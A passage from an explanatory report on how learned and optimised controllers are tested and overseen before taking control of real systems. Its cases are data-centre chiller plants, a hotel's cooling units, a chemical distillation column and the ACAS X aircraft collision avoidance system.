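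The other symbols stand for measurements and values set by the manager. The formula makes sense if *t*₁ is a water temperature and *o*₁ is the outdoor temperature. For example, if *l*₁ = 48, *h*₁ = 42, *l*₂ = 60, *h*₂ = 90 and *h*₃ = 50, all in °F, the water's target is 48 when it is 60 or cooler outside and 42 when it is 90 or hotter, with a straight line in between. The limit is three degrees above the target but never above 50, so on a 75-degree day the target is 45 and the limit is 48. An operator might describe this as colder water on hotter days, with a small margin.

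Sensible limits can also contradict each other. Suppose a plant must run at least two chillers when the load exceeds a threshold, each running chiller needs 1,000 gallons of water a minute, and the flow may change by at most 300 gallons a minute per step. One chiller is running with a flow of 1,500 when the load crosses the threshold. Two chillers need 2,000, but the flow can reach only 1,800, so no command satisfies all three limits. Luo and colleagues discovered similar conflicts when their program returned no action. Engineers could look for them earlier with a solver like the one that checked toy Pong.

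Other limits were too strict. The existing rule-based controller sometimes took prohibited actions that the learned policy would also have taken if allowed. Some outcome limits were so tight that both controllers kept breaking them. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax these limits. If a plant has run for years outside a stated limit, that is fair evidence that the limit is too tight. But the old rules may also have been causing slow, unnoticed damage, so an engineer should ask why each limit was on the list before changing it.

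### Unit tests for the networks

The first networks' predictions often did not depend on the settings at all, a fault that the usual accuracy figures did not reveal. The old rules always responded to a situation in the same way, so many settings hardly varied in the historical records, and a network could predict energy use well from the weather and the cooling load alone. When the engineers changed the number of chillers in the input, the prediction did not change, so using such a network to compare 100,000 settings would not help find a better one.

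Luo and colleagues borrowed an idea from software development, where a unit test checks one small piece of a program. They first used expert knowledge and historical data to identify a few dozen relationships that describe how the plant should respond to a change. For example, at a cooling load of 200 tons (about 700 kW), two chillers use more power than one, but at 800 tons they use less. They then generated a large set of tests from these relationships. Each test changes only one setting in a recorded situation and compares the change in the prediction with the expected change.

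In response to the tests, the team cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it. They accepted a sometimes higher average prediction error in return for predictions that responded more realistically to the settings. They also stopped training on data from the old rules, although they had about ten times as much of it as data from the learned policy. The policy's data included deliberate experiments, so it showed more clearly what each setting does.

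To compare models, they combined all the tests into one score, the average difference between predicted and expected change, scaled for each relationship. They relied mainly on this score to decide whether to deploy a new model. But averaging can hide a serious fault. With 30 relationships, a model with an error of 0.1 on each scores 0.1. A model with an error of 0.05 on 29 of them and 1.5 on the last scores 0.098, which is slightly better, although it may predict the effect of one setting in the wrong direction. An engineer should also set a maximum error for each relationship.

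Like the demand tests for traffic formulas, these tests cover only selected situations. They check the predictions, not the commands that the search selects. The program also retrains the networks every day, so a pass applies only to the version tested.

### Alternate days

For three months at each site, the learned policy and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days. A week has an odd number of days, so each controller ran on every day of the week. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned policy used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the savings might be larger at an average plant.

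This is much better evidence than a comparison with past performance, but it doesn't cover all conditions equally. One test ran from July 19 to November 1, 2021, so it missed winter and spring. The policy saved most in cool weather and at low load. On hot days the machines run close to capacity, which leaves fewer choices to optimise. Savings also grew during the test, but the team was fixing software and the weather was getting cooler, so learning may not be the reason.

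The policy stayed within the outcome limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. That is reassuring for a manager who was content with the old rules.

The old rules ran the plant by default, and the learned policy could take control only after an operator switched it on. Control returned to the rules automatically if the policy broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. DeepMind or Trane could also switch the policy off. After any of these handovers, a person had to switch the policy back on. Because the rules take over in whatever state the policy has left the plant, an engineer should also test how well they recover from unusual states.

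### Learning from old records alone

Google's method learns partly by experimenting on the plant. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by training only on recorded data. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used it in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Their policy sets the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air into the room. Before letting any policy control the units, they tested candidate policies on recorded data and inspected the commands each would have given. The data centre first let them control four units per room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven.

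The reported savings were 14 to 21%, with no safety violations in over 2,000 hours of operation. The percentages refer to the energy these units use per kilowatt-hour used by the servers. In one room, the units' energy use fell from about 4.3% to 3.4% of the servers' use, so the largest saving was roughly 1% of the servers' electricity. These figures exclude the chillers, and the policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could have moved some of the work to the chillers. Any such shift was probably small, because the speed of the water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water stayed about the same in before-and-after comparisons.

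The temperature limit enters this method as a penalty in the reward, not as a filter on commands. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air, the penalty is proportional to

ln(1 + e^(*T* − 25)),

where *T* is the reading in °C and 25 is the limit. The penalty is 0.69 at 25 degrees, 2.13 at 27 and 0.31 at 24. If one sensor rises from 25 to 27 while four others fall from 25 to 24, the total penalty goes down slightly. The reward can therefore favour a violation at one sensor, which the 45°F test in the Trane trials would have ruled out whenever the networks predicted it. On the other hand, the penalty never quite reaches zero, so the policy always has a reason to keep the air somewhat below the limit.

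Zhan and colleagues found no violations in 2,000 hours of operation, which is only 83 days. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, this record gives 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once every four weeks. The old controllers also stayed below 25 degrees in a two-week comparison, so the trial shows that the learned policy saved energy without obvious harm, but it doesn't show that the policy was safer.

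In a small test room with 22 servers, where riskier comparisons were possible, two other learning methods used little energy but broke a stricter limit of 22 degrees. The new method stayed within that limit in each six-hour test.

The researchers also smoothed the commands by averaging each one with the previous four. This protects the fans from abrupt changes but slows the response to an emergency, and an engineer who approves the policy has to approve that delay as well. If the policy suddenly raises a fan's command from 40% to 90%, the fan receives 50% at first and reaches 90% only 20 minutes later.

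### Rehearsing in a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation that continually adjusts itself to match sensor readings from a real plant. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose testing every command in a twin before sending it to the equipment. Several learned policies each suggest an action, and the twin predicts what would happen. If an action would break a limit, the program replaces it with the nearest safe one. The program then selects the best candidate, which an expert can approve, change or reject.

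The expert check brings back some of the work that Google's operators wanted to get rid of. With a decision every few minutes, people could realistically review only the unusual ones. There is still demand for more oversight. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make data-centre decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

In their case study, the best policy used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and always kept the servers' intake air between 18 and 27 degrees and between 30 and 60% humidity. These results come from the twin of a real data centre, not the data centre itself. The policies were also trained in the twin, so they could have learned to exploit its errors. After calibration, its predictions of total cooling power were off by 1.86% on average. That is almost half the saving, although errors that affect both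 controllers equally would cancel out. Zhang and colleagues report the twin's errors for six quantities, but not for the temperature or humidity of the servers' intake air. The claim that the policy stayed within the limits therefore depends on predictions whose accuracy they don't report.

A twin can also help engineers understand a policy. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to find where the savings came from. The learned policy chose colder water, which made the chillers use more energy but saved a larger amount in pumping and air flow. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) train policies in a simulation of Frontier's cooling and copy them into decision trees that operators can check.

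### Running in shadow

In shadow mode, a policy receives live measurements and calculates commands, but the old controller continues to run the plant. The hotel system described in *From Data to Valves* has been in shadow mode since September 19, 2026. Its learned policy calculates valve commands for 104 cooling units, but none of these commands has reached a valve.

The trial has already exposed problems that the historical data did not. The fan was off in 23% of readings from the small room units, although the training data represented those fans as always on. For the same type of unit, the policy kept jumping between extreme valve positions. The energy meter needed repair, so there was no way to estimate savings. Tests also found that 78 units reported their status as active while the software was withholding their commands. An operator relying on the status display would have been wrong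 about which controller was in charge.

Shadow mode shows what a policy would command in current conditions, but not whether those commands would keep a room comfortable. If the policy would close a valve and the old controller leaves it open, the room stays cool because of the old controller. The hotel project therefore distinguishes what each stage of testing can establish. Simulation supports claims about the simulator, and tests on recorded data show how the policy's choices compare with past ones. Only an active pilot can establish the effect on comfort and energy. The pilot would need about four weeks to confirm a 10% saving to within 5 percentage points at 68% confidence, and about four months to confirm a 5% saving to within 2.5 points.

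The project abandoned its first simulator for the same reason that Luo and colleagues had to repair their networks. The old controller opens valves when rooms are hot, so open valves and hot rooms occur together in the hotel's records. The simulator looked up similar moments in those records and reproduced this pattern instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. On 26 of 45 units, opening the valve in the simulator reduced energy use.

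When the policy takes control, fixed rules will let it move a valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. This action constraint is easy to guarantee, but it means a closed valve needs about 50 minutes to open fully, however hot the room is. The rules for switching between controllers are lenient. A unit can qualify for active control after five hours in shadow if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, and it loses control automatically only when the measured rate reaches 60%. Operators can set a stricter standard, because no command reaches a valve until the unit is also registered as live.

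### How much evidence comes from real plants

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviews 28 studies of methods for controlling data centres, including cooling and job scheduling. Eighteen studies tested their methods only in simulation or on recorded data, two on a test rig or in the field, and three in a production facility. For buildings in general, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which 11% of reinforcement learning studies had tried their controllers in a real building.

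Ullah and colleagues also argue that nobody can rank the methods by their reported savings. One review they cite gives ranges of 5 to 90% for simple rules and 2 to 89% for machine learning. The ranges are so wide because the studies use different baselines and count different equipment. None of the 28 studies accounts for water use, although cooling towers work by evaporating water.

One person made these counts by classifying the studies from their abstracts, so a paper that mentions water only in the main text would count as omitting it. Companies also publish few of their results, so more learned controllers may be running than the literature shows.

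Published results can also overstate how well a policy keeps its constraints. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) compares a learned policy with rule-based control of an Australian university's chillers. A chiller should not run too far below its capacity, and the learned policy broke this lower limit more often than the rules did, though only briefly and when little cooling was needed. The paper nevertheless concludes that the policy was better at keeping constraints, and reports that the chillers ran at 83% of capacity on average, versus 81% under the rules.

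## A distillation column: engineering review before direct control

For six months, operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, tested a learned policy by typing its recommendations into the control system before they let it move the valves directly. Google's data centres also went from recommendations to direct control, but because the operators there wanted to be rid of the manual work.

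The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker that was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, supplied the policy. Almost everything known about the project comes from these companies. The fullest account of the stages is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of coverage sponsored by Yokogawa. It reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, at Yokogawa's user conference.

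### Two valves every 15 minutes

The policy controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation separates liquids by boiling point, and butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so small disturbances matter. If the liquid level fluctuates, product quality can suffer. The column gets its heat partly from steam, which is expensive, and partly from waste heat, which costs almost nothing but varies with the weather and the rest of the plant. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level steady and use as much waste heat as possible.

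Most of the process already ran automatically under two conventional methods. PID control calculates a correction from the gap between a measurement and its target. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model to predict the process and adjusts the PID targets accordingly. According to Yokogawa (2022), PID works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and APC works poorly with rapid vaporisation or large changes in the raw material. The plant had tried and failed to automate the two valves with its existing systems. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, says in Koul's *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious* (2022) that using the unstable waste heat puts quality at risk, while using ordinary heat gives up the saving.

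Sakura's team wanted to keep conventional control where it worked, so they looked for a task that still needed frequent operator actions and had a clear aim, useful data and a worthwhile effect on quality and energy use. The task they chose also made the policy easier to review, because the policy issues only two commands and decides once every 15 minutes, which gives a person time to consider each command and type it in. Yokogawa now offers the same kind of controller for cycles as short as 0.01 seconds, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature*, and nobody could approve each command at that speed.

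### Learning from about 30 trials

Yokogawa developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. It learns on a simulator in only about 30 trials.

The last three words of the name refer to a way of learning in small steps. *Dynamic Policy Programming with Function Approximation* explains that the method subtracts a penalty when a new policy departs far from a baseline, such as the previous version. In simplified form, if *p*(*a*) is the old probability of choosing action *a* in some state, the new probability is

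*p*′(*a*) ∝ *p*(*a*) × e^(η*Q*(*a*)),

where *Q* is the estimated total reward and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the policy chooses between two valve movements with equal probability, and the first trials suggest that one is worth 1 point more. A policy that always takes the highest *Q* would switch to that movement completely. With η = 1, this method raises its probability from 50% to 73%. If the next trials suggest the opposite, the probability goes back to 50%, so a few misleading trials do little damage.

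"Kernel" means that the algorithm estimates the value of a new situation from similar ones it has already met, so it learns more from each trial. "Factorial" means that it splits the choice of action into parts. Five valves with ten settings each have 100,000 combinations, but the algorithm has only 50 settings to consider if it can treat the valves separately. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, tested a close relative of FKDPP on a simulated chemical plant. It learned a stable policy without a model of the plant and performed about as well as a state-of-the-art controller that had one.

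Kanokogi also attributes the speed to knowledge of plant control that Yokogawa built into the algorithm (Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A*, 2022). PTQ (2025) describes another plant controller that trained on hundreds of thousands of simulations. The two counts may not measure the same thing, since one trial can contain many decisions. But a policy with little training may have encountered few rare situations, which leaves more for the reviewers to find.

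The reward includes penalties for moving away from the desired outcome, which discourage violations but don't rule them out. The temperature limit in the Chinese data centre was also a penalty and had the same weakness.

### What the engineers reviewed

Yokogawa and JSR started the project in August 2020. They built a simulator of the column, trained the policy on it and then compared the policy's commands with plant records. The test data came from a year of real operation, according to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document that covers this project.

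The reviewers asked whether the control was stable and what the policy did when problems occurred. They then repeated the review with live data, checking product quality and asking whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the team sent it back to training.

The engineers had to be able to explain the policy's commands, whereas inspecting a decision tree means reading the policy itself. They could explain the commands only for the situations they looked at. A plausible explanation can also be wrong, and a good valve movement could have failed the review because it was unfamiliar. Like the hotel's shadow mode, past records can't show what a different command would have done.

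Yokogawa also checked the policy against the Liaison Council's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). The guidelines separate "risk avoidance" from "performance" and set a required level for each, so a large energy saving cannot make up for a safety problem. The first risk requirement for the column was to stay within the equipment's safe operating specifications. The developers met it by limiting the range of the policy's output. An engineer can verify this kind of action constraint without examining the policy. The second requirement, stable output under various conditions, is much harder to verify.

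The published assessment describes the advisory version, in which an operator decides whether to use each recommendation. The same government document covers a system by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks that controls its plant directly. Its developers required it to indicate when the plant had left the conditions it was trained on. The column's list has no such requirement, which is reasonable while an operator checks every recommendation but less so once the policy acts without that check. An engineer who moves a policy from advice to direct control should therefore repeat the assessment.

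The assessment was also not fully independent. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the Yokogawa manager who proposed the project and the JSR manager who took it up had worked together on the committee that wrote the guidelines. They knew the requirements well, but they were judging their own project. Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi told Hydrocarbon Processing that the industry still needs third-party guidelines.

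### Six months of typing

In the next stage, operators reviewed the live recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. At one decision every 15 minutes, the policy could produce about 17,500 recommendations in six months. Unlike shadow mode, this stage showed how the real column responded to the policy's choices.

It did so only for the choices that operators accepted. If they rejected the strangest 2%, the column never ran on those commands until the policy took direct control, when nobody filtered them out. The companies' accounts don't include how many recommendations the operators rejected or why. That record would be one of the most useful products of the stage, because engineers could use it to decide what to examine before removing the human check.

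### Barriers outside the policy

Under direct control, the policy sends its valve settings to the plant's distributed control system (DCS), which operators use to run the process. Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits restrict what the policy can command, and the column's existing alarms and interlocks remain active. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. Separate emergency equipment can shut the process down, and operators can switch the policy off.

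Like the conflict monitor at a road junction, these barriers work the same way whoever or whatever issued the command, so engineers can test them without knowing what the policy will do. Suppose an alarm sounds when the column is 70% full and the process shuts down at 85%. If the worst permitted valve settings raise the level by 1 percentage point a minute, operators have 15 minutes to respond before the shutdown. At 5 points a minute, they have three. Engineers need a model of the column for this calculation, but not of the policy, and they can tighten the valve limits until operators have enough time.

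Plants already use hazard reviews of this kind, such as HAZOP, in which a team works through what would happen if, say, a flow were too high or too low. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* clarifies how AI assessment relates to these reviews. But a learned policy can invalidate an old hazard review. According to the plant's staff, FKDPP can operate both valves at the same time, which a person can't do. A review that considered only one wrong valve setting at a time would therefore have to be extended.

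The barriers protect people and equipment, but not the product. Butadiene can fail its specification while the column stays well within its alarm limits. For quality and steam use, ENEOS Materials therefore had to rely on the engineers' judgement and on experience with the running column. Nobody has published a proof that the policy keeps the level within its band, which at the time of Yokogawa's account was 5% either side of the target. Such a proof would be difficult. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints as still a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control.

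### From 35 days to four years

The policy first controlled the column from January 17 to February 21, 2022. It ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by a Yokogawa vice president, says that the companies had defined success beforehand as at least 30 days and that the run ended because of planned maintenance, so they didn't pick a good stretch afterwards. The same article says that the column had made good product most of the time under manual control, with occasional brief upsets, so 35 days without an upset is only modest evidence of better quality.

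The test resumed after the maintenance and continued for about a year, through a seasonal temperature range of about 40 degrees. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the policy in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model. By the same calculation as for the Chinese data centre, four years without a problem gives 95% confidence that such problems happen less than about once every 16 months. That is a good record for steam use and quality, but it is little evidence about rare accidents, which a chemical plant has to keep far less frequent than once every 16 months.

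The count is also valid only if the policy stayed the same, and Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether it did. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. Its later customer story says that a new, more stable version began operation in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the 35-day run. Both can be true if they refer to different shutdowns or if Yokogawa counts the new version as the same model. The distinction matters to an engineer because a changed policy needs a new review.

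The best-known result is a 40% reduction in steam use compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not apply to the whole plant. The result also compares steam use before and after the change, rather than on alternate days, the method Luo and colleagues used to separate a policy's effect from other changes.

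The long review takes up a substantial part of the deployment time. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan says a typical deployment takes one to two years, and 30 learning trials can't account for most of that time. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, criticises conventional APC for taking seven to eight months.

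### Did the operators trust it?

The operators had more say than most users of a learned policy. Their satisfaction was one of the review criteria, and for six months they could reject any recommendation. Sakura believes this period helped them understand and trust the model.

The engineering review did not make the policy fully predictable to the operators. During the 35 days of direct control, operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop it. He explained that they were nervous because it used the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The engineers had already sent back behaviour they found hard to explain, so a command can pass that review and still surprise an operator.

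The staff member added that operators now feel comfortable leaving the valves to the policy. A colleague said that people could learn new techniques from watching it, and another said it was 100% reliable. One of them held a workshop for younger employees, asked where else they would like to use FKDPP, and got more suggestions than he had expected. All these statements come from a customer story on Yokogawa's website, and the people quoted had won a company award for the project, so an independent survey of the operators would be better evidence.

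The operators' behaviour is more informative, but it also has more than one explanation. Leaving the policy on for four years suggests that they accepted it, and it spared them a task that came up every 15 minutes, day and night. But during the first 35 days they phoned to ask permission before stopping it, in a test that needed 30 days of uninterrupted control to succeed, so they may have left it on because they were told to. A log of how often operators have switched the policy off since then, and why, would help to show whether they trust it or are following instructions.

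Too much trust would also be a problem, because the operators are one of the barriers. Kanokogi says that people still have to monitor the process and that their experience is very important for recovering from unexpected disturbances. For this column, returning to conventional operation means adjusting two valves by hand every 15 minutes, because the existing automation never worked for this task. Operators who joined after 2022 may have little practice at it. If the safety case assumes that they can take over, the plant has to train them regularly by having them do it.

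## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs for engineers and alerts for pilots

A pilot who hears "Climb, climb" from a collision avoidance system has about five seconds to start climbing, whereas the chemical plant's operators had up to 15 minutes to consider each command. The system is the last barrier against a collision when air traffic control and the pilots' visual lookout have failed to keep aircraft apart.

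Airliners now carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows hand-written rules. Its planned successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up its advice in a computer-optimised table. Engineers write a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move, and a program calculates the best advice for every situation in the model, so, as with a learned policy, nobody writes the individual decisions by hand. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, an overview from a Massachusetts computing centre, describes the system as machine learning, although the table does not come from trial and error. Unusually, researchers have documented both how engineers check the system and how pilots respond to it.

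### From rules to a table

TCAS locates nearby aircraft from the replies of their transponders, radio devices that report altitude. It projects both flight paths forward in straight lines. If they would come too close too soon, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". A traffic advisory, which only warns the pilots to look for the other aircraft, usually comes first.

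Writing rules by hand does not guarantee that anyone will still understand them later. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) reports that TCAS contains rules whose justification has been lost. The rules also failed in a situation their designers had not expected. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS instructed one aircraft to climb and another to descend. The pilot who should have climbed followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend. TCAS did not reverse its instruction to the other aircraft, and the two collided. Engineers later modified TCAS to handle this specific case.

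*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how ACAS X replaces the rules. It models encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, which uses states and actions as reinforcement learning does. A state describes the positions and velocities of the two aircraft, and the model may need as many as 10 million states. The actions are the possible advisories, or no advisory. Near-collisions carry a large penalty and alerts a small one. There is an extra penalty for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb or descent.

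If J(*s*) is the lowest expected total cost from state *s*, then

J(*s*) = min over *a* of [c(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) J(*s*′)],

where c is the immediate cost of action *a*, P is the probability that it leads to state *s*′, and the sum covers all possible next states. The program starts at the moment of the potential collision, where it knows every cost, and works backwards one time step at a time. This method, dynamic programming, takes about 10 minutes on one processor thread and produces a table of about 300 megabytes.

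Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and 1 point for an alert. If staying silent leads to a near-collision in one case out of 2,000, the expected penalty for silence is 0.5 points. Even an alert that removes all the risk has a higher penalty than that, so the table recommends silence. If the risk is one in 100, the expected penalty for silence is 10 points, and the alert is justified. The balance between missed dangers and unnecessary alerts therefore depends on the penalties the designers choose.

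In flight, ACAS X estimates the state once per second and looks up the advice in a 300-megabyte table of numbers. The table is too large for anyone to read, but engineers can plot slices of it. One plot surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years by showing that when the other aircraft was at nearly the same altitude, the best action was sometimes to wait. After a short delay, it could be clearer which aircraft would end up higher, which could avoid an unnecessary alert or one that would later need reversing.

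### Proving when advice is safe

The table optimises average performance under its model, so it gives no guarantee for any single encounter. To get one, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They determined the geometric configurations in which a given advisory is safe under stated assumptions, and proved the result with theorem-proving software.

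A simplified case shows what such a configuration looks like. Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same altitude, and one gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Its pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. These are the standard assumptions in TCAS. The height gained *t* seconds after the advisory is

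4(*t* − 5)² feet

until the aircraft reaches its climb rate at 8.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. After that it gains 25 feet every second, and it reaches 100 feet after 10.6 seconds. A near-collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The advisory is therefore safe if more than 10.6 seconds remain before the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot takes eight seconds to react, the aircraft needs 13.6 seconds.

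The proof uses formulas of this kind, so it covers infinitely many starting positions and every moment in between. It also doesn't depend on how the advice was produced. Engineers can therefore replace the table and keep the proof, which they can't do with solver proofs for decision trees because those have the controller built in. They only have to compare the new table's advice with the safe configurations.

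Jeannin and colleagues made this comparison with the version of ACAS X then under development and found cases where its advice conflicted with their theorem. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extends the proof to later advisories in the same encounter. This matters because an advisory that is unsafe if the pilot follows it to the end may be acceptable if the system can still correct it in time.

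A conflict with the theorem is a reason to investigate, but it is not always a mistake in the table. In the example with costs, the table gives no alert even though one case in 2,000 ends in a near-collision. That choice violates a safety theorem, but a designer who wants few false alarms may accept it. In some encounters, no safe option may remain by the time the other aircraft turns towards danger. The engineer has to separate the conflicts that the designers accepted for a reason from those that nobody intended.

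The proof also depends on how the other aircraft behaves. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later used hybrid games, models in which players can have opposing aims. If the other aircraft is an opponent in such a game, the advice has to work against every manoeuvre the model allows.

### Neural networks in place of the table

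ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns, so its table of scores must also cover horizontal positions and headings. This makes the table very large, and researchers trained neural networks to reproduce its scores in much less memory. Unlike the distilled decision trees, these networks are harder to check than the original.

The prototype used 45 networks, one for each combination of a previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A solver therefore treats each unit as a choice between two linear rules. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that these choices make the search grow exponentially. 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

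*Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver that avoids trying most combinations of active and inactive units. It first treats each unit's input and output as separate numbers that may temporarily be inconsistent. It then fixes the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. The solver could check networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could handle.

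Each property described a single decision. One was that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not output "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre needed). Another was that it does output this if the other aircraft is far enough away. Checking a property took from minutes per network to about 50 hours for the slowest check that finished. The solver proved most of the properties but found inputs that violated some, and a few checks ran out of time.

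Even if a network has all these properties, the aircraft may still collide. Suppose the network used after a left turn always advises a right turn, and the network used after a right turn always advises a left turn. Neither ever outputs "clear of conflict", so both pass the first check, but the aircraft weaves from side to side and stays on its collision course. Finding this fault requires a model of how the aircraft moves and how the system switches between networks. Also, a proof about the original table does not apply to the networks.

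Solvers now check single decisions much faster, as the aircraft benchmark in the survey by Marzari and colleagues showed, but closed-loop proofs have not improved as much. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), published in November, adapts the solver to convolutional networks, the type usually used to process images. This could become relevant to unmanned aircraft that detect others by camera, which the design of ACAS X allows for. But a proof that covers small changes to an image's pixels would not cover every way a distant aircraft can look against cloud.

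### Alerts that pilots will accept

A collision avoidance system can also alert pilots too often. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, 51% of recorded TCAS advisories in the United States involved aircraft that were deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically in good visibility. In some situations, more than 80% of alerts occurred during normal procedures with no risk of collision. A pilot who has had several such alerts has good reason to doubt the next one.

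This is why ACAS X penalizes every alert and adds a further penalty for reversals. The designers also counted how often an advisory sent an aircraft through the other's altitude. They reasoned that a reversal or crossing may confuse pilots or make them mistrust the system unless it is obviously necessary. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) treats acceptability as an aim alongside safety. The engineers revised the penalties over six rounds. In each round, a team of experts examined simulated encounters and asked for changes, and the engineers adjusted the logic and repeated the simulations.

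Kochenderfer and colleagues report these results for simulations of the same encounters under both systems:

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions, relative to having no system | 0.0896 | 0.0480 |
| Alerts, aircraft deliberately 500 feet apart | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Alerts, aircraft deliberately 1,000 feet apart | 2,023 | 444 |
| Alerts, approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

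ACAS X cut the risk remaining under TCAS by almost half and the overall alert rate by 40%. The article also gives a 54% improvement in safety, but 54% is the share of TCAS's risk that remains. Alerts became more frequent on parallel approaches because the designers had not included these in the model, and the optimisation could only weigh the trade-offs in situations that the model covered.

In one encounter, TCAS instructed the pilots to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then to climb instead, and then weakened the instruction. ACAS X issued only "Do not descend", which the crew probably did not intend to do anyway. Experts who reviewed simulated flight paths judged the ACAS X alert easier to accept. New human-in-the-loop studies and a flight test, in which crews would judge the alerts, had not yet taken place.

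The available simulator evidence on what makes pilots comply concerns TCAS. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied from beginning to end in only 68% of runs. Changing the traffic display had no significant effect, but a training programme was effective. Having the aircraft respond automatically increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced compliance with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

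### How often pilots follow the advice

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) is the largest recent European measurement. It analysed 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, taken from 12 months of radar data covering over nine million flight hours. In the United States, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) analysed 80,955 encounters that began with an advisory to climb or descend.

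| Data | What counted as following | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, after 8 seconds | Required vertical speed | 37.9% |
| Europe, after 12 seconds | Required vertical speed | 55.1% |
| Europe, after 8 seconds | Speed achievable after a normal reaction | 55.0% |
| Europe, after 12 seconds | Speed achievable after a normal reaction | 53.7% |
| United States, within 15 seconds | At least 400 feet per minute in the right direction | 56% |

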